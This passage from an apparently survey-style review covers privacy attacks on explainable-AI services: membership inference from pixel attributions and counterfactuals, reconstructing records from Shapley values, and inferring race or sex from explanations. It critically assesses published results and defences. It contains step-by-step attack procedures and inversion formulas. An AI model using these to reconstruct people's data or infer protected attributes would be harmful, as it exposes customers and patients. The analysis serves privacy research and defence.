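Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Please Tell Me More*, returned to image classifiers and tested seven explanation methods, including SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME. They first repeated the older approach of giving an attack network the explanation together with the loss. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the network identified 0.3% to 0.6% of the members in CIFAR-100. An attack using only the model's outputs identified 0.5%, so the explanations again added almost nothing.

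They then used each explanation to decide which parts of an image to damage:

1. Request an explanation and rank the pixels by their scores.
2. Blot out the highest-ranked pixels in stages, replacing each with a weighted average of its neighbours, and record the model's confidence at each stage. Repeat the process starting with the lowest-ranked pixels.
3. Do the same with a shadow model, for which membership is known, and keep the stages at which members and non-members differ most.
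4. Train a network to recognise members from those stages, the loss and the image's class, and apply it to the target.

Removing the most important pixels lowered the model's confidence more for members than for non-members. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model relies more heavily on the key features of images it was trained on. This is compatible with the earlier finding that predictions for members are more stable, because that finding concerns tiny changes, whereas this attack removes whole parts of an image. Confidence also fell more for members among images with a loss below 0.01, where a loss attack can't tell members from non-members.

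The table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Dataset | Older attacks on outputs alone | New attack without explanations | New attack with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2–0.5% | 3.9% | 4.3–5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0–0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0–1.3% |
| CINIC-10 (a larger relative of CIFAR-10) | 0.2–0.5% | 0.5% | 1.8–2.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.1–0.2% | 0.6% | 0.6–1.4% |

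The version without explanations grouped pixels of similar colour and texture and masked the groups. On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement over the older attacks came from querying the model with many damaged copies of each image, which anyone with access to a prediction API can do. The AUC was 0.935 without explanations and 0.932 to 0.940 with them. But on CINIC-10, explanations raised the share of members found about fourfold.

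These comparisons don't isolate marginal leakage perfectly, because one version removes single pixels and the other removes groups. A closer comparison changed only how the CIFAR-100 attack chose pixels, picking them at random instead of with Grad-CAM. The share of members found fell from 5.0% with Grad-CAM to 3.4% with random choice.

The researchers also tested an attacker who cannot see the target's explanations and uses a shadow model's instead. On CIFAR-100, this attack had an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931 and found 2.2% to 3.7% of members. Oksuz and colleagues quote these figures as representative in their 2026 review, although the attack did better with the target's own explanations. It also did better with no explanations than with the shadow model's, so an inaccurate map of the important pixels may be less useful to an attacker than no map.

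More computing power can make up for a lack of explanations. On CIFAR-10, LiRA with 16 shadow models found 1.1% of members, and adding the new attack raised this to 2.6%. With 256 shadow models, LiRA found 7.2% alone and 8.3% with the new attack. An attacker with 256 shadow models and no explanations would find over five times as many members as the new attack did alone.

The attack also needs the model's confidence scores and many queries per image, so a label-only service or a strict query limit would hinder it. It depended less on matching data, since training the shadow model on other pictures of the same kinds of objects lowered the share of CIFAR-10 members found only from 1.2% to 1.0%. The attack still worked against MemGuard, a defence that distorts confidence scores. Private training weakened it but greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

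*TIER* (2026), a paper on defences, treats this attack as the state of the art. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) report an attack that reveals up to 74.9% more about membership.

### Counterfactuals as a measure of distance

If training pushes the boundary away from members, an attacker could look for them by measuring each record's distance from it. A counterfactual gives a rough measurement, because it lies on the other side of the boundary. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) flagged a refused applicant as a member if the counterfactual was unusually far away. The attack needs one explanation per person and no true label. In a stronger version, the attacker trains shadow models to learn what distance to expect for that applicant if the record was not in the training data. The best result, on a home-equity loan dataset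 called HELOC with 23 features, was an AUC of 0.679. The attack found 5.13% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, about five times as many as guessing would. On Adult and a set of diabetic patients' records, the AUC was only about 0.50 to 0.51. The HELOC result also required reversing the rule, because members' counterfactuals were closer than non-members'. The service in that test created counterfactuals with a generative model, and Pawelczyk and colleagues note that such models tend to produce records close to their own training data.

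### One LIME explanation per person

Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, showed that LIME can also supply a distance. The distance comes from LIME's linear model. If z is the record in the scaled form that LIME uses, w the list of weights and w₀ the constant, then w₀ + w · z is LIME's estimate of the probability of the predicted class. The attack takes the place where this estimate equals 0.5 as the decision boundary, and the distance to it is

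d = |w₀ + w · z − 0.5| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. With weights of 0.3 and −0.4, the length is 0.5. A record with an estimated probability of 0.9 is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 from the boundary, and one with an estimated probability of 0.6 is 0.2 from it.

The distance is larger when the model is more confident, which increases the numerator, and when the attribution weights are smaller, which decreases the denominator. The 2019 attack on LIME used only the variance of the weights. The new attack also requires the constant w₀, so a service that displays only a list of important features would not return enough information.

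LIME's line can be far from the real boundary. In the logistic example, an applicant with p = 0.99 is 4.6/‖w‖ from the boundary, where w is now the logistic model's own weights. If LIME reproduced the gradient exactly, the formula would give 49.5/‖w‖. For the applicant with p = 0.6, both distances are about 0.4/‖w‖. The attack can still work despite these errors if the records stay in roughly the right order, because it only compares each distance with a threshold.

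The attacker sets the threshold using a small calibration set of records known to be members or non-members. The attacker also uses this set to learn whether members tend to be farther from the boundary or closer to it. The attacker then needs one explanation per person, but no confidence scores, true labels or shadow models.

Hamdache and colleagues tested the attack on Purchase, Texas, Adult and Location (a small dataset with 446 features). They also applied it to three kinds of counterfactual. NICE starts from the nearest record with a different prediction, Wachter's method searches by optimisation, and Growing Spheres searches outwards from the original record. The figures are accuracies on equal numbers of members and non-members.

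| Source of the signal | Queries per person | Purchase | Location | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap attack, no explanation | 1 | 69.2% | 66.1% | 65.2% |
| LIME | 1 | 85.0% | 71.0% | 64.0% |
| NICE | 1 | 84.8% | 74.0% | 62.7% |
| Wachter | 1 | 92.1% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Growing Spheres | 1 | 95.0% | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| Earlier boundary attack using labels only | about 10,000 | 87.4% | 89.2% | 80.3% |

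LIME scored almost 16 points higher than the gap attack on Purchase and 5 points higher on Location, but about 1 point lower on Texas. An attacker who knew the true labels in Texas would therefore have done slightly better with the gap attack, while one who didn't know them could have used LIME to score 14 points above guessing. On Adult, the counterfactual attacks scored between 49% and 51%, and the LIME distances of members and non-members overlapped almost completely.

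The last row comes from an earlier study of other models, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little. Still, it shows that an attacker with enough queries can find the boundary without explanations. With fewer than 100 queries per person, this attack beat the gap attack by only about 4 points. Explanations therefore help an attacker most when the service limits queries, as with evasion.

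The counterfactual attacks did much better here than in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests, probably because these datasets have hundreds or thousands of features rather than a few dozen. A failed search can also suggest that a record was in the training data. On Texas, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 95.9% of non-members but only 78.4% of members, presumably because more of the members' records were too far from the boundary for the search to reach it.

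On images, the attack's accuracy depended on how the service made its counterfactuals. When the service blurred parts of the picture until the label changed, the attack was 72.2% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 65.5% on CIFAR-100. With DiVE, which alters pictures using a generative model, accuracy rose to 84.3% and 75.3%. Members' counterfactuals were closer with DiVE, as in the HELOC test. The researchers had trained DiVE's generator on most of the same pictures as the target, so some of the leak may come from memorization by the generator rather than the classifier.

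### What the high accuracies leave out

Hamdache and colleagues cite the argument for measuring attacks at low false-positive rates, but they report only accuracy and AUC. Their method also chooses the threshold that makes errors about equally common among members and non-members. With LIME on Purchase, it flags roughly 85% of members and 15% of non-members. If the hospital attacker with 100,000 records achieved the same rates, about 5% of the flags would be correct. With the rates for Growing Spheres on Purchase, 16% would be correct. A stricter threshold might do better, but the tests included at most 700 non-members for each tabular dataset, which is too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%, since that would be less than one person.

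The results still weaken the earlier conclusion that LIME is safe. The 2019 attack may have failed because it used the wrong statistic, since the variance of LIME's weights leaves out the estimated probability. But the two studies also used different networks and amounts of training data, and Hamdache and colleagues did not rerun the variance attack on their own models, which would have shown how much of the improvement comes from the distance formula. On Texas, where the earlier evidence against LIME attacks was strongest, the new attack still performed worse than the gap attack.

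They did not test SHAP because its values do not provide a distance. But the sum of the SHAP values shows how far a hidden score is from the average, as it did with the credit model. A caller who got only a label and the SHAP values for the predicted class could therefore rank people in that class by the model's confidence. Confidence was nearly as useful as the loss in Shokri and colleagues' tests, so hiding the probabilities while publishing SHAP values may protect members very little.

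The calibration set is the hardest part of the attack to obtain. Hamdache and colleagues say about 30 records are enough and about 100 work best. In one test on Purchase with LIME, calibrating on two records gave a threshold of 10.76 and the rule that members are closer to the boundary, which misclassified many non-members. With about 30 records, the threshold fell to 5.72 and the rule became stable. The paper's comparison with other attacks also lists 30 calibration requests, but its data description gives 270 to 300 members and the same number of non-members for the tabular experiments. The difference may not matter much, because with Wachter's counterfactuals on Purchase, 30 records from each group gave 92.8% accuracy, about the same as the full set.

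Even if the attacker needs only 30 records, they must already know that some of them were in the training data. A hospital that contributed patient records to a shared model could use those records to look for patients from the other hospitals. A leak of part of the training data would also be enough. A rival lender or an ordinary applicant would rarely have a list of known members. They could set the threshold by training shadow models on similar records, as in the 2019 attack, but would then lose the new attack's main practical advantage.

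## Reconstructing a customer's data from a Shapley report

In feature inference, the attacker has only the explanation of a person's record and uses it to work out the record itself, which a membership inference attacker would already have. The victim does not have to be in the training data, because the explanation describes whatever record the service has just scored.

Suppose a thief obtains the lender's explanation for the applicant with an income of 40 and three missed payments. It lists −20 for income, −80 for missed payments and 0 for age, without the applicant's data. A thief who knows the model's weights and the baseline can reverse the calculation:

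xᵢ = bᵢ + φᵢ/wᵢ

Income is 50 + (−20)/2 = 40, and the number of missed payments is 1 + (−80)/(−40) = 3. The thief can't work out the applicant's age, because age has a weight of 0 and so gets the same attribution for every applicant.

The prediction alone would reveal much less. A score of 560 fits an income of 20 with two missed payments, 40 with three, or 60 with four. More queries would not help the thief choose among these, because they provide information about the model, not this applicant. The thief also can't calculate the attributions from predictions, since that requires the applicant's record. Extra predictions can often replace explanations in attacks that copy a model or look for its training records, but they can't in this attack, so the marginal leakage from the explanation remains however many queries the thief makes.

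If the service returned input gradients instead, a stolen explanation would reveal nothing about the applicant, because this model's gradient is the same for every applicant.

### An exact result for linear regression

The thief doesn't need to know the weights or the baseline beforehand. Toma and Kikuchi, in *Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI metrics*, prove that an attacker can learn how to reverse a linear model from the explanations of other records. The attacker sends those records to the service and fits a linear regression that predicts each feature from the Shapley values. With n features, n + 1 sufficiently varied records are enough. For the credit model, the attacker would find

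income = 50 + 0.5 × (attribution of income)

missed payments = 1 − 0.025 × (attribution of missed payments)

The constants are the baseline values, and the slopes are 1 divided by the weights. The proof requires exact Shapley values. It also divides by each weight, so it doesn't apply to a feature with a weight of zero.

In *Mitigation and Evaluation the Risk of Feature Inference Attack*, Toma and Kikuchi attacked a linear model in an experiment on the Adult census data. Using 1,600 auxiliary records, they recovered all 14 features of every test record. They counted a category as recovered if it matched, and a number if it was close enough to the true value. In a worked example with four features, the linear attack had no error. When they replaced the attacker's linear regression with a decision tree, the average error rose to 1.00, although the true values only ranged from −0.4 to 2.2. The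 attacker therefore benefits from knowing what type of model the target is.

In Toma and Kikuchi's larger tests, some errors remained when the attacker had few records. They attribute these errors to the service estimating Shapley values by sampling. In a linear model, sampling the order in which features change can't cause the errors, but drawing background records at random could.

### Attacks on more complex models

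*Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) tested whether the same idea works on nonlinear models. Luo and colleagues used Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit, a Python package that they ran on their own server. Their experiments show what these products' explanations reveal, but they trained the target models themselves and did not steal any real customer's report.

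They used six real datasets, plus three synthetic ones for a separate test.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 14 |
| Bank | Whether a customer will take out a deposit | 20 |
| Credit | Whether a credit-card customer is creditworthy | 23 |
| Diabetes | Readmission to hospital | 24 |
| Insurance | Whether a customer has caravan insurance | 85 |
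| IDA | Whether a truck's air-pressure system caused a fault | 170 |

For each dataset, Luo and colleagues trained a neural network, a random forest, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary between classes. They also trained gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. They trained each model on 60% of the records, gave the attacker another 20%, and tested the attacks on the remaining 20%.

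They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so an error of 10% means a tenth of the feature's full range. If incomes ran from 0 to 200, a 10% error would put the attacker off by 20 on average, half the income of an applicant who earns 40.

### How much information a score contains

Luo and colleagues first estimate how much a Shapley value reveals about its feature. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their result, in bits, is

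I(xᵢ; φᵢ) = ½ × log₂(σ_φ²/σ_ε²)

where σ_φ² is the variance of the feature's Shapley values and σ_ε² is the variance of the noise that sampling adds. Suppose the attribution of income has a standard deviation of 40 points and the noise has one of 10. The ratio of the variances is 16, which gives 2 bits. That is as much as the attacker would learn by finding out which of four equally likely income groups the applicant belongs to.

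The information falls to zero only if the noise accounts for all the variation in the scores, which makes the explanation useless. Luo and colleagues conclude that a meaningful Shapley value always reveals something about the person's data.

The formula assumes that the Shapley values and the noise both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Luo and colleagues tested the Shapley values that Google returned for the Bank and Diabetes datasets and found no significant departure from such a distribution, though that doesn't prove the assumption correct.

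The formula also assumes that once a feature's value is fixed, only sampling noise can change its Shapley value. This holds for a linear model with a fixed baseline. But if the lender adds the 30-point penalty for a low income combined with more than two missed payments, the attribution of income also depends on missed payments and reveals less about income than the formula suggests. Even an exact attribution may not identify the feature's value. For example, if a model uses the square of a feature, 3 and −3 receive the same attribution.

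### The first attack: learning from similar records

The first attack assumes that the attacker has auxiliary records from the same population as the victim's. A rival bank could use its own customers, for instance. The attack works as follows:

1. Send each auxiliary record to the explanation API and save the Shapley values.
2. Train a small neural network to predict the features of a record from its Shapley values, with a penalty that discourages it from fitting the noise.
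3. Enter the victim's Shapley values into the network and read off the estimated features.

This attack replaces the regression in Toma and Kikuchi's linear attack with a neural network. The network takes the whole explanation as input, so it can account for interactions between features and use one feature's score to estimate another feature's value.

Luo and colleagues originally supported this attack with a theorem, but withdrew it in a revised version of the paper after finding an error in the proof. Neither the attacks nor their results depended on the theorem. The researchers now rely on the fact that no two records in their experiments had the same Shapley values. This is weak evidence that an attacker can reverse the calculation, because long lists of decimals rarely match exactly, and two very different people could still have nearly identical Shapley values. The network's success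 on records it had not seen is better evidence.

### The second attack: random queries

In the second attack, the attacker has no auxiliary data and makes up records at random. Luo and colleagues approximate the model by a sum of separate functions, one for each feature:

f(x) ≈ f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

In such a model, the Shapley value of a feature depends only on that feature and its baseline:

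φᵢ ≈ fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ)

The attacker can therefore estimate each feature separately:

1. Send the random records to the service and save their Shapley values.
2. For one feature, collect all the records whose Shapley value differs from the victim's by less than a fifth of the range observed for that feature. If there are fewer than 30, add the next closest.
3. If the feature's values in these records span more than 0.4 of its full range, give up on it. Otherwise, use their average as the estimate.

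Suppose the attacker sends the lender 100 made-up applications with incomes spread evenly between 0 and 100. The attributions of income run from −100 to +100, so the attacker accepts any score within 40 points of the victim's −20. The accepted applications have incomes between 20 and 60 and average about 40, which is the victim's true income. For an applicant with an income of 10, the accepted incomes would run from 0 to 30 and average 15, which is too high because there are no negative incomes to balance the higher ones. Every application has the same score for age as the victim, so the attacker gives up on estimating age.

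Luo and colleagues also derive a bound on the error. If 30 matching records span a tenth of the feature's range, the estimate has about a 75% chance of being within 0.2 of the true value. If they span half the range, the bound guarantees only a 61% chance that the error is below 0.6, which is of little use for a feature that runs from 0 to 1. The measured errors are more informative than the bound, which also treats the victim's value as another random draw from the matching records, although real customers are not random.

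### What 100 queries revealed

With 100 queries, the average error was about 10% for the first attack and 14% for the second. The first attack estimates every feature. Luo and colleagues say the second recovered at least 30% of the features, but they count every feature it estimates as recovered, even if the estimate is inaccurate. The table shows the share of features the second attack estimated on Google Cloud with 100 and 1,600 queries.

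| Dataset | Neural network | SVM | Random forest | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 59% → 80% | 56% → 96% | 45% → 59% | 47% → 75% |
| Diabetes | 39% → 83% | 38% → 70% | 28% → 45% | 32% → 54% |
| IDA | 78% → 100% | 90% → 96% | 31% → 49% | 29% → 38% |
| Insurance | 95% → 97% | 61% → 75% | 32% → 45% | 30% → 34% |

Two of the results at 100 queries are slightly below 30%. More queries let the attacker estimate more features but improved accuracy only a little. For the neural network on Credit, going from 100 to 1,600 queries reduced the error by 0.03 for the first attack and 0.05 for the second. A query limit would therefore have to be very strict to prevent the first attack.

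Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable, followed by SVMs, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Luo and colleagues attribute this to how smoothly each model responds to its features. A neural network's output often changes almost linearly with an important feature, while a decision tree's output changes in jumps. If the lender's trees treated all incomes between 35 and 50 alike, the explanation could at best reveal that the applicant's income was in that range.

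Toma and Kikuchi repeated both attacks on the Adult dataset and got different results. The first attack had the lowest error against the random forest with every auxiliary dataset size except the smallest. In the second, more queries did not improve the estimates. They had turned each category into a separate yes-or-no column, which expanded 14 features to 119, so the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable. Still, how models rank in vulnerability may depend on how the model's owner prepares the data.

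On the three platforms, the second attack estimated the following shares of features in the Bank dataset.

| Model | IBM toolkit | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 88% | 93% | 98% |
| SVM | 47% | 46% | 65% |
| Random forest | 41% | 42% | 49% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 34% | 34% | 60% |

Microsoft and IBM both used SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, while Google sampled up to 50 orderings of the features. Luo and colleagues suggest that SHAP's estimates may contain larger errors. They report using 1,000 queries for this comparison, but several of their Google figures for Credit and Diabetes match the 1,600-query results to four decimal places. Some of Google's apparent vulnerability may therefore come from extra queries. The first attack also worked on all three platforms, with similar errors on Microsoft and IBM.

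Less precise explanations offered little protection. On gradient-boosted trees trained on Credit, the second attack estimated 48.2% of features from exact Shapley values. It still estimated 46.9% when the values were approximated from only 37 random orderings, which allows sampling errors of up to a fifth of the range of the scores.

### Why important features leak most

Suppose sampling shifts each attribution in the credit example by 10 points. The attacker divides by the weight, so the estimate of income is off by 10/2 = 5. The estimate of missed payments is off by only 10/40 = 0.25, so rounding gives the right answer. Noise matters less for features that affect the prediction more, because their attributions change more with their values.

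Luo and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 12 features. In one dataset, three features determined the class and the other nine were random. The first attack had errors of 0.04 to 0.06 on the three important features and 0.12 to 0.13 on the others. In another dataset, some features were combinations of the important ones. One of these combinations had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's output, but the attack recovered it with an error of 0.04, probably because the attacker could work it out from the other scores.

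The pattern was less regular in real data. On Credit, the error was 0.06 for the feature most strongly correlated with the output and 0.28 for one with almost no correlation. On Diabetes, the corresponding errors were nearly equal, at 0.124 and 0.129. The error also depends on how much a feature's values vary between people. If nearly all patients have the same value, an attacker can guess it without an explanation. Oksuz and colleagues warn that a low average error can also hide the exact recovery of one especially sensitive feature.

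When a lender refuses a borrower, the facts that led to the refusal are often the most exposed. An attacker who wants only one sensitive attribute, such as race, may be able to infer it even if the model does not use it directly.

### Comparison with guessing and with LIME

Luo and colleagues compare their attacks only with random guesses. They do not test an attacker who has the victim's prediction but no explanation, so they do not measure the explanation's marginal leakage. For the first attack, each guess is another record drawn from the same population. On a neural network trained on Adult and deployed on Google Cloud, the average errors were as follows.

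| What the attacker has | Average error |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.0768 |
| DeepLIFT, a backpropagation-based attribution | 0.1527 |
| LIME | 0.1878 |
| No explanation, random guess | 0.1933 |

An attacker with auxiliary data could do better than guessing a random record. If 90% of people have the value 0 for a yes-or-no feature and the rest have 1, a random draw has an average error of 0.18, while always guessing 0 has an error of 0.10. Guessing each feature's median never does worse on average than a random draw, and it at most halves the error. On Adult, that would leave an error of at least 0.097, so the attack on Shapley values would still do better. The attacks on LIME and DeepLIFT might do worse than the median.

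The victim's prediction would improve the guess somewhat, but on Adult that prediction is a single probability and the record has 14 features, so it probably can't account for most of the difference between 0.1933 and 0.0768.

Toma and Kikuchi ran the first attack against LIME on the Adult, Bank and Credit datasets. It did better than random guessing, although its average error was higher than with Shapley values. This contradicts Luo and colleagues' conclusion that their attacks are specific to Shapley values. In *AIモデルの説明可能性 Shapley値からの属性推定リスクの評価とその対策*, Toma reports results for four types of non-linear model. With 100 auxiliary records, the attack correctly estimated 65% of features from Shapley values and 62% from LIME. With 1,600 records, it correctly estimated 77% from Shapley values and 83% from LIME. Toma suggests that an attacker needs more data to learn how to reverse LIME.

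LIME's default output for tabular data can reveal part of a record without any attack. If a lender's explanation reads "income between 35 and 50: −12", anyone who sees it learns that the applicant's income is in that range.

### Defences that Luo and colleagues tried

Luo and colleagues rounded the Shapley values so that each feature could have only 5, 10 or 20 different scores. This weakened the second attack but had little effect on the first, which uses the whole list of values. Even five possible scores for each of 14 features allow about six billion different explanations. Rounding also makes explanations less useful, because different people may receive the same one.

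They then trained the neural networks with dropout, which switches off random units during training to stop a model from memorising its data. Dropout generally made the attacks more accurate because it smoothed the model's response to its features. The second attack estimated fewer features only at the highest dropout setting, where the model no longer learned properly. Since the leak doesn't come from memorisation, training methods that protect the people in the training data may not protect a new applicant.

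If a service publishes scores for only the most important features, an attacker can estimate fewer features but estimates them slightly more accurately, because those features leak the most. On Bank, the first attack's average error fell from 0.064 when the service published all the scores to 0.055 when it published only the top fifth. On Adult, the error fell from 0.091 to 0.082.

Luo and colleagues did not test differential privacy. They argue that applying it to the explained record would require giving different people nearly indistinguishable explanations, which would defeat the purpose of explaining individual decisions.

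### How an attacker would get the report

Customers already know their own data, so the danger is secondary disclosure, when someone else sees their report. Luo and colleagues suggest that a company might send explanations to an outside provider to check a model for bias or errors, or that a customer might post one on social media. Both might think the numbers are harmless once the income and payment history have been removed.

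Besides the report, the attacker needs access to the explanation API, or enough other records with their explanations, to learn how the scores relate to the features. The model and baseline must not have changed since the service produced the report. If the lender had since raised the baseline income from 50 to 60, an attacker who learned the new baseline would estimate the applicant's income as 60 + (−20)/2 = 50 instead of 40. The attack also needs numerical scores, which a letter that says only "too many missed payments" would not contain.

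An attacker who can steal the report may also be able to steal the data used to produce it. Luo and colleagues note that IBM's demonstration and the SHAP library display a person's features beside the scores, so a screenshot would reveal the record directly. Google's demonstration displayed only the scores. The attack is therefore most useful against a company that protects its customers' records more carefully than their explanations, for example by keeping the explanations in a log that more employees can read.

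The same problem arises when a company deletes a customer's data. If the lender erased the application but kept the applicant's name with the scores −20, −80 and 0, its staff could still calculate the income and the number of missed payments. Luo and colleagues therefore argue that a right to have personal data erased should cover explanations too. Oksuz and colleagues also regard explanation reports as sensitive data and recommend limiting who can access them and how long companies keep them.

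## Inferring race, sex or a face from an explanation

In attribute inference, an attacker tries to learn a particular fact about a customer, such as race or sex, without reconstructing the whole record. *Robust Privacy* (2026) traces the idea to a study of a model that recommended doses of the drug warfarin. An attacker who knew a patient's recommended dose and some background facts could infer the patient's genetic markers.

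*Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (Duddu and Boutet, 2022) presents an attack that uses feature attributions, whereas the previous one used predictions. The attacker has auxiliary records that include race and sex, gets the target model's explanation for each record, and trains a classifier to predict race or sex from the attributions. The attacker then applies the classifier to the explanation for someone whose race or sex is unknown.

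### When the model uses the attribute

Suppose the lender's model adds 10 points for men, with sex coded as 1 for men and 0 for women. If half of all applicants are men and the baseline is the average applicant, the baseline value for sex is 0.5. Sex then gets an attribution of +5 for every man and −5 for every woman, so anyone who sees the explanation can tell the applicant's sex. The score alone reveals much less, because income and missed payments affect it too.

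In Duddu and Boutet's version of this setting, the attacker sees the model's outputs but doesn't see or choose the inputs. They tested it on neural networks trained on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, Credit and Law School. The Law School dataset covers 21,790 law students, and the model predicts who will get high first-year grades. They generated the explanations with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad and GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients at random points between the baseline and the input.

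They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of people labelled male who are men) with recall (the share of men labelled male):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An attack can get a high F1 score without learning anything. In the Adult data, 68% of people are men, so an attacker who always answers "male" has a precision of 0.68, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.81. In general, if the share of people with an attribute is p, always guessing that a person has it gives an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p).

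The table compares the attack with the constant answer and with an earlier attack on predictions. The class shares and the results for predictions come from *Dikaios* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022). *Dikaios* also notes that the "race" column in its Credit results is really age. The same is probably true of the later paper, which reuses its setup.

| Dataset and attribute | Explanations (range over four methods) | Predictions only | Constant answer |
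|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.95–0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Adult, sex | 0.91–0.96 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.95–1.00 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.95–0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Law School, race | 0.93–0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Law School, sex | 0.56–0.99 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Credit, age | 0.80–0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Credit, sex | 0.73–0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Explanations clearly reveal race in COMPAS and sex in Adult and COMPAS. On Law School, GradientSHAP and SmoothGrad reveal sex almost perfectly, while the other two methods do worse than always guessing the same value. On Credit, no explanation does better than such a constant guess.

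The attacker often needs little more than the sensitive attribute's attribution score. When Duddu and Boutet gave their attack classifier only the attribution for race and the explainer's error estimate, it still inferred race on COMPAS with an F1 score of 0.95 to 0.99. SmoothGrad did as well as the other explainers, although it returns slopes, which would be the same for everyone in a linear model. The slopes of these neural networks must therefore have varied with race.

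In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) repeated this version of the attack with smaller networks on most of the datasets, and replaced Law School with the hospital records of diabetic patients. The attack again came closest to random guessing on Credit. SmoothGrad leaked less than integrated gradients, and LIME less than SHAP. The attack worked better on the hospital model than on the Credit model, even though the hospital model was right about only 57% of new patients, where guessing would give 50%. A model that predicts little better than chance can therefore still reveal patients' sex through its explanations. Allana and colleagues did not test an attacker who saw only the model's predictions.

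### When the owner removes the attribute

A lender might delete race from its data, but other features can still carry information about it. Suppose applicants come in equal numbers from two postcodes. In postcode A, 80% of people are white, and in postcode B, 20% are. The model doesn't take race as an input, but it deducts 30 points for living in B. If the explanation compares each applicant with a baseline person from A, the attribution for postcode is 0 for people in A and −30 for people in B.

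An attacker with explanations for people of known race would soon learn how the postcode score relates to race. An applicant with a score of −30 has an 80% chance of being non-white, compared with 50% for applicants in general. Postcode is a proxy for race here, and the explanation separates its effect from the effects of income and missed payments.

Duddu and Boutet tested whether training the models without race and sex prevents the attack. The attack's average F1 score was 0.83 for race and 0.77 for sex, and they conclude that it does not. But guessing the same value for everyone would have averaged about 0.85 for race and 0.80 for sex.

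| Dataset and attribute | Explanations (range over four methods) | Predictions only | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Adult, sex | 0.82–0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.63–0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.86–0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Law School, race | 0.93–0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Law School, sex | 0.54–0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Credit, age | 0.79–0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
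| Credit, sex | 0.72–0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Only the result for sex in the Adult data beats the constant answer. The gap between explanations and predictions has also almost disappeared.

The F1 score may understate the leak, because the attacker sets the classifier's threshold to maximise it, which favours giving nearly everyone the same answer. Balanced accuracy is a better measure. It averages the success rates for the two groups, so giving everyone the same answer scores 50%. Duddu and Boutet don't report it, but their precision and recall imply roughly 67% to 71% for sex in Adult and 57% to 61% for race in COMPAS. The explanations therefore reveal something about an attribute that the model was never given.

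Predictions reveal about as much as explanations do. A second attack by Aalmoes and colleagues, which used only predictions and a threshold chosen to balance the two kinds of error, reached a balanced accuracy of 67% for sex in Adult and 62% for race in COMPAS. The explanation attack might have done somewhat better with a threshold chosen in the same way. The comparison is also imperfect because Aalmoes and colleagues tested their attacks on people in the target model's training data, whereas Duddu and Boutet used people outside that data.

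Duddu and Boutet also gave their classifier both explanations and predictions, and overall it did no better than with explanations alone. When it inferred sex in the Adult dataset, its F1 score dropped from 0.82–0.85 to 0.63–0.70. They take this as a sign that explanations are a strong target for attack on their own. But a good classifier could have ignored the predictions, so the drop mainly shows that theirs was hard to train.

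Equalising predictions between groups may not stop explanations from revealing which group a person belongs to. If the lender gave 30 points for another characteristic that everyone in postcode B and nobody in A has, the two postcodes would score the same on average, but postcode's attribution would still be −30 in B. Aalmoes and colleagues tested two training methods meant to treat groups equally, and found that their effect on attribute inference from predictions varied a lot with the make-up of the data.

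### What an attacker who has the input can already infer

When Duddu and Boutet removed race and sex, they let the attacker choose the inputs. Such an attacker already knows the applicant's postcode and, without contacting the lender, can infer that someone in postcode B has an 80% chance of being non-white. The attacker learns nothing more about race from seeing that the postcode has an attribution of −30.

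This is true in general when the model doesn't use the attribute. Let s be the sensitive attribute, x the rest of the record and φ(x) the explanation. The service calculates φ(x) from x without seeing s, so

I(s; φ(x)) ≤ I(s; x)

where I is mutual information, as in the analysis of Shapley values. The explanation can't reveal more about a person's race than the record it describes. It could still help an attacker who has the record but too little data to know which features go with race. Duddu and Boutet's attacker has auxiliary records labelled with race and sex, so the obvious comparison is a classifier trained on the records themselves. They don't include one.

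In statistics, imputation means filling in a missing value from the rest of a record. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) examines the question in its title, and *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) uses imputation as the baseline for attacks that single out the groups whose attributes are easiest to infer. Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing attribute inference with both the most common answer and the information in proxy features. Their review still repeats Duddu and Boutet's conclusion that explanations outperform predictions, although the results without race and sex barely support it.

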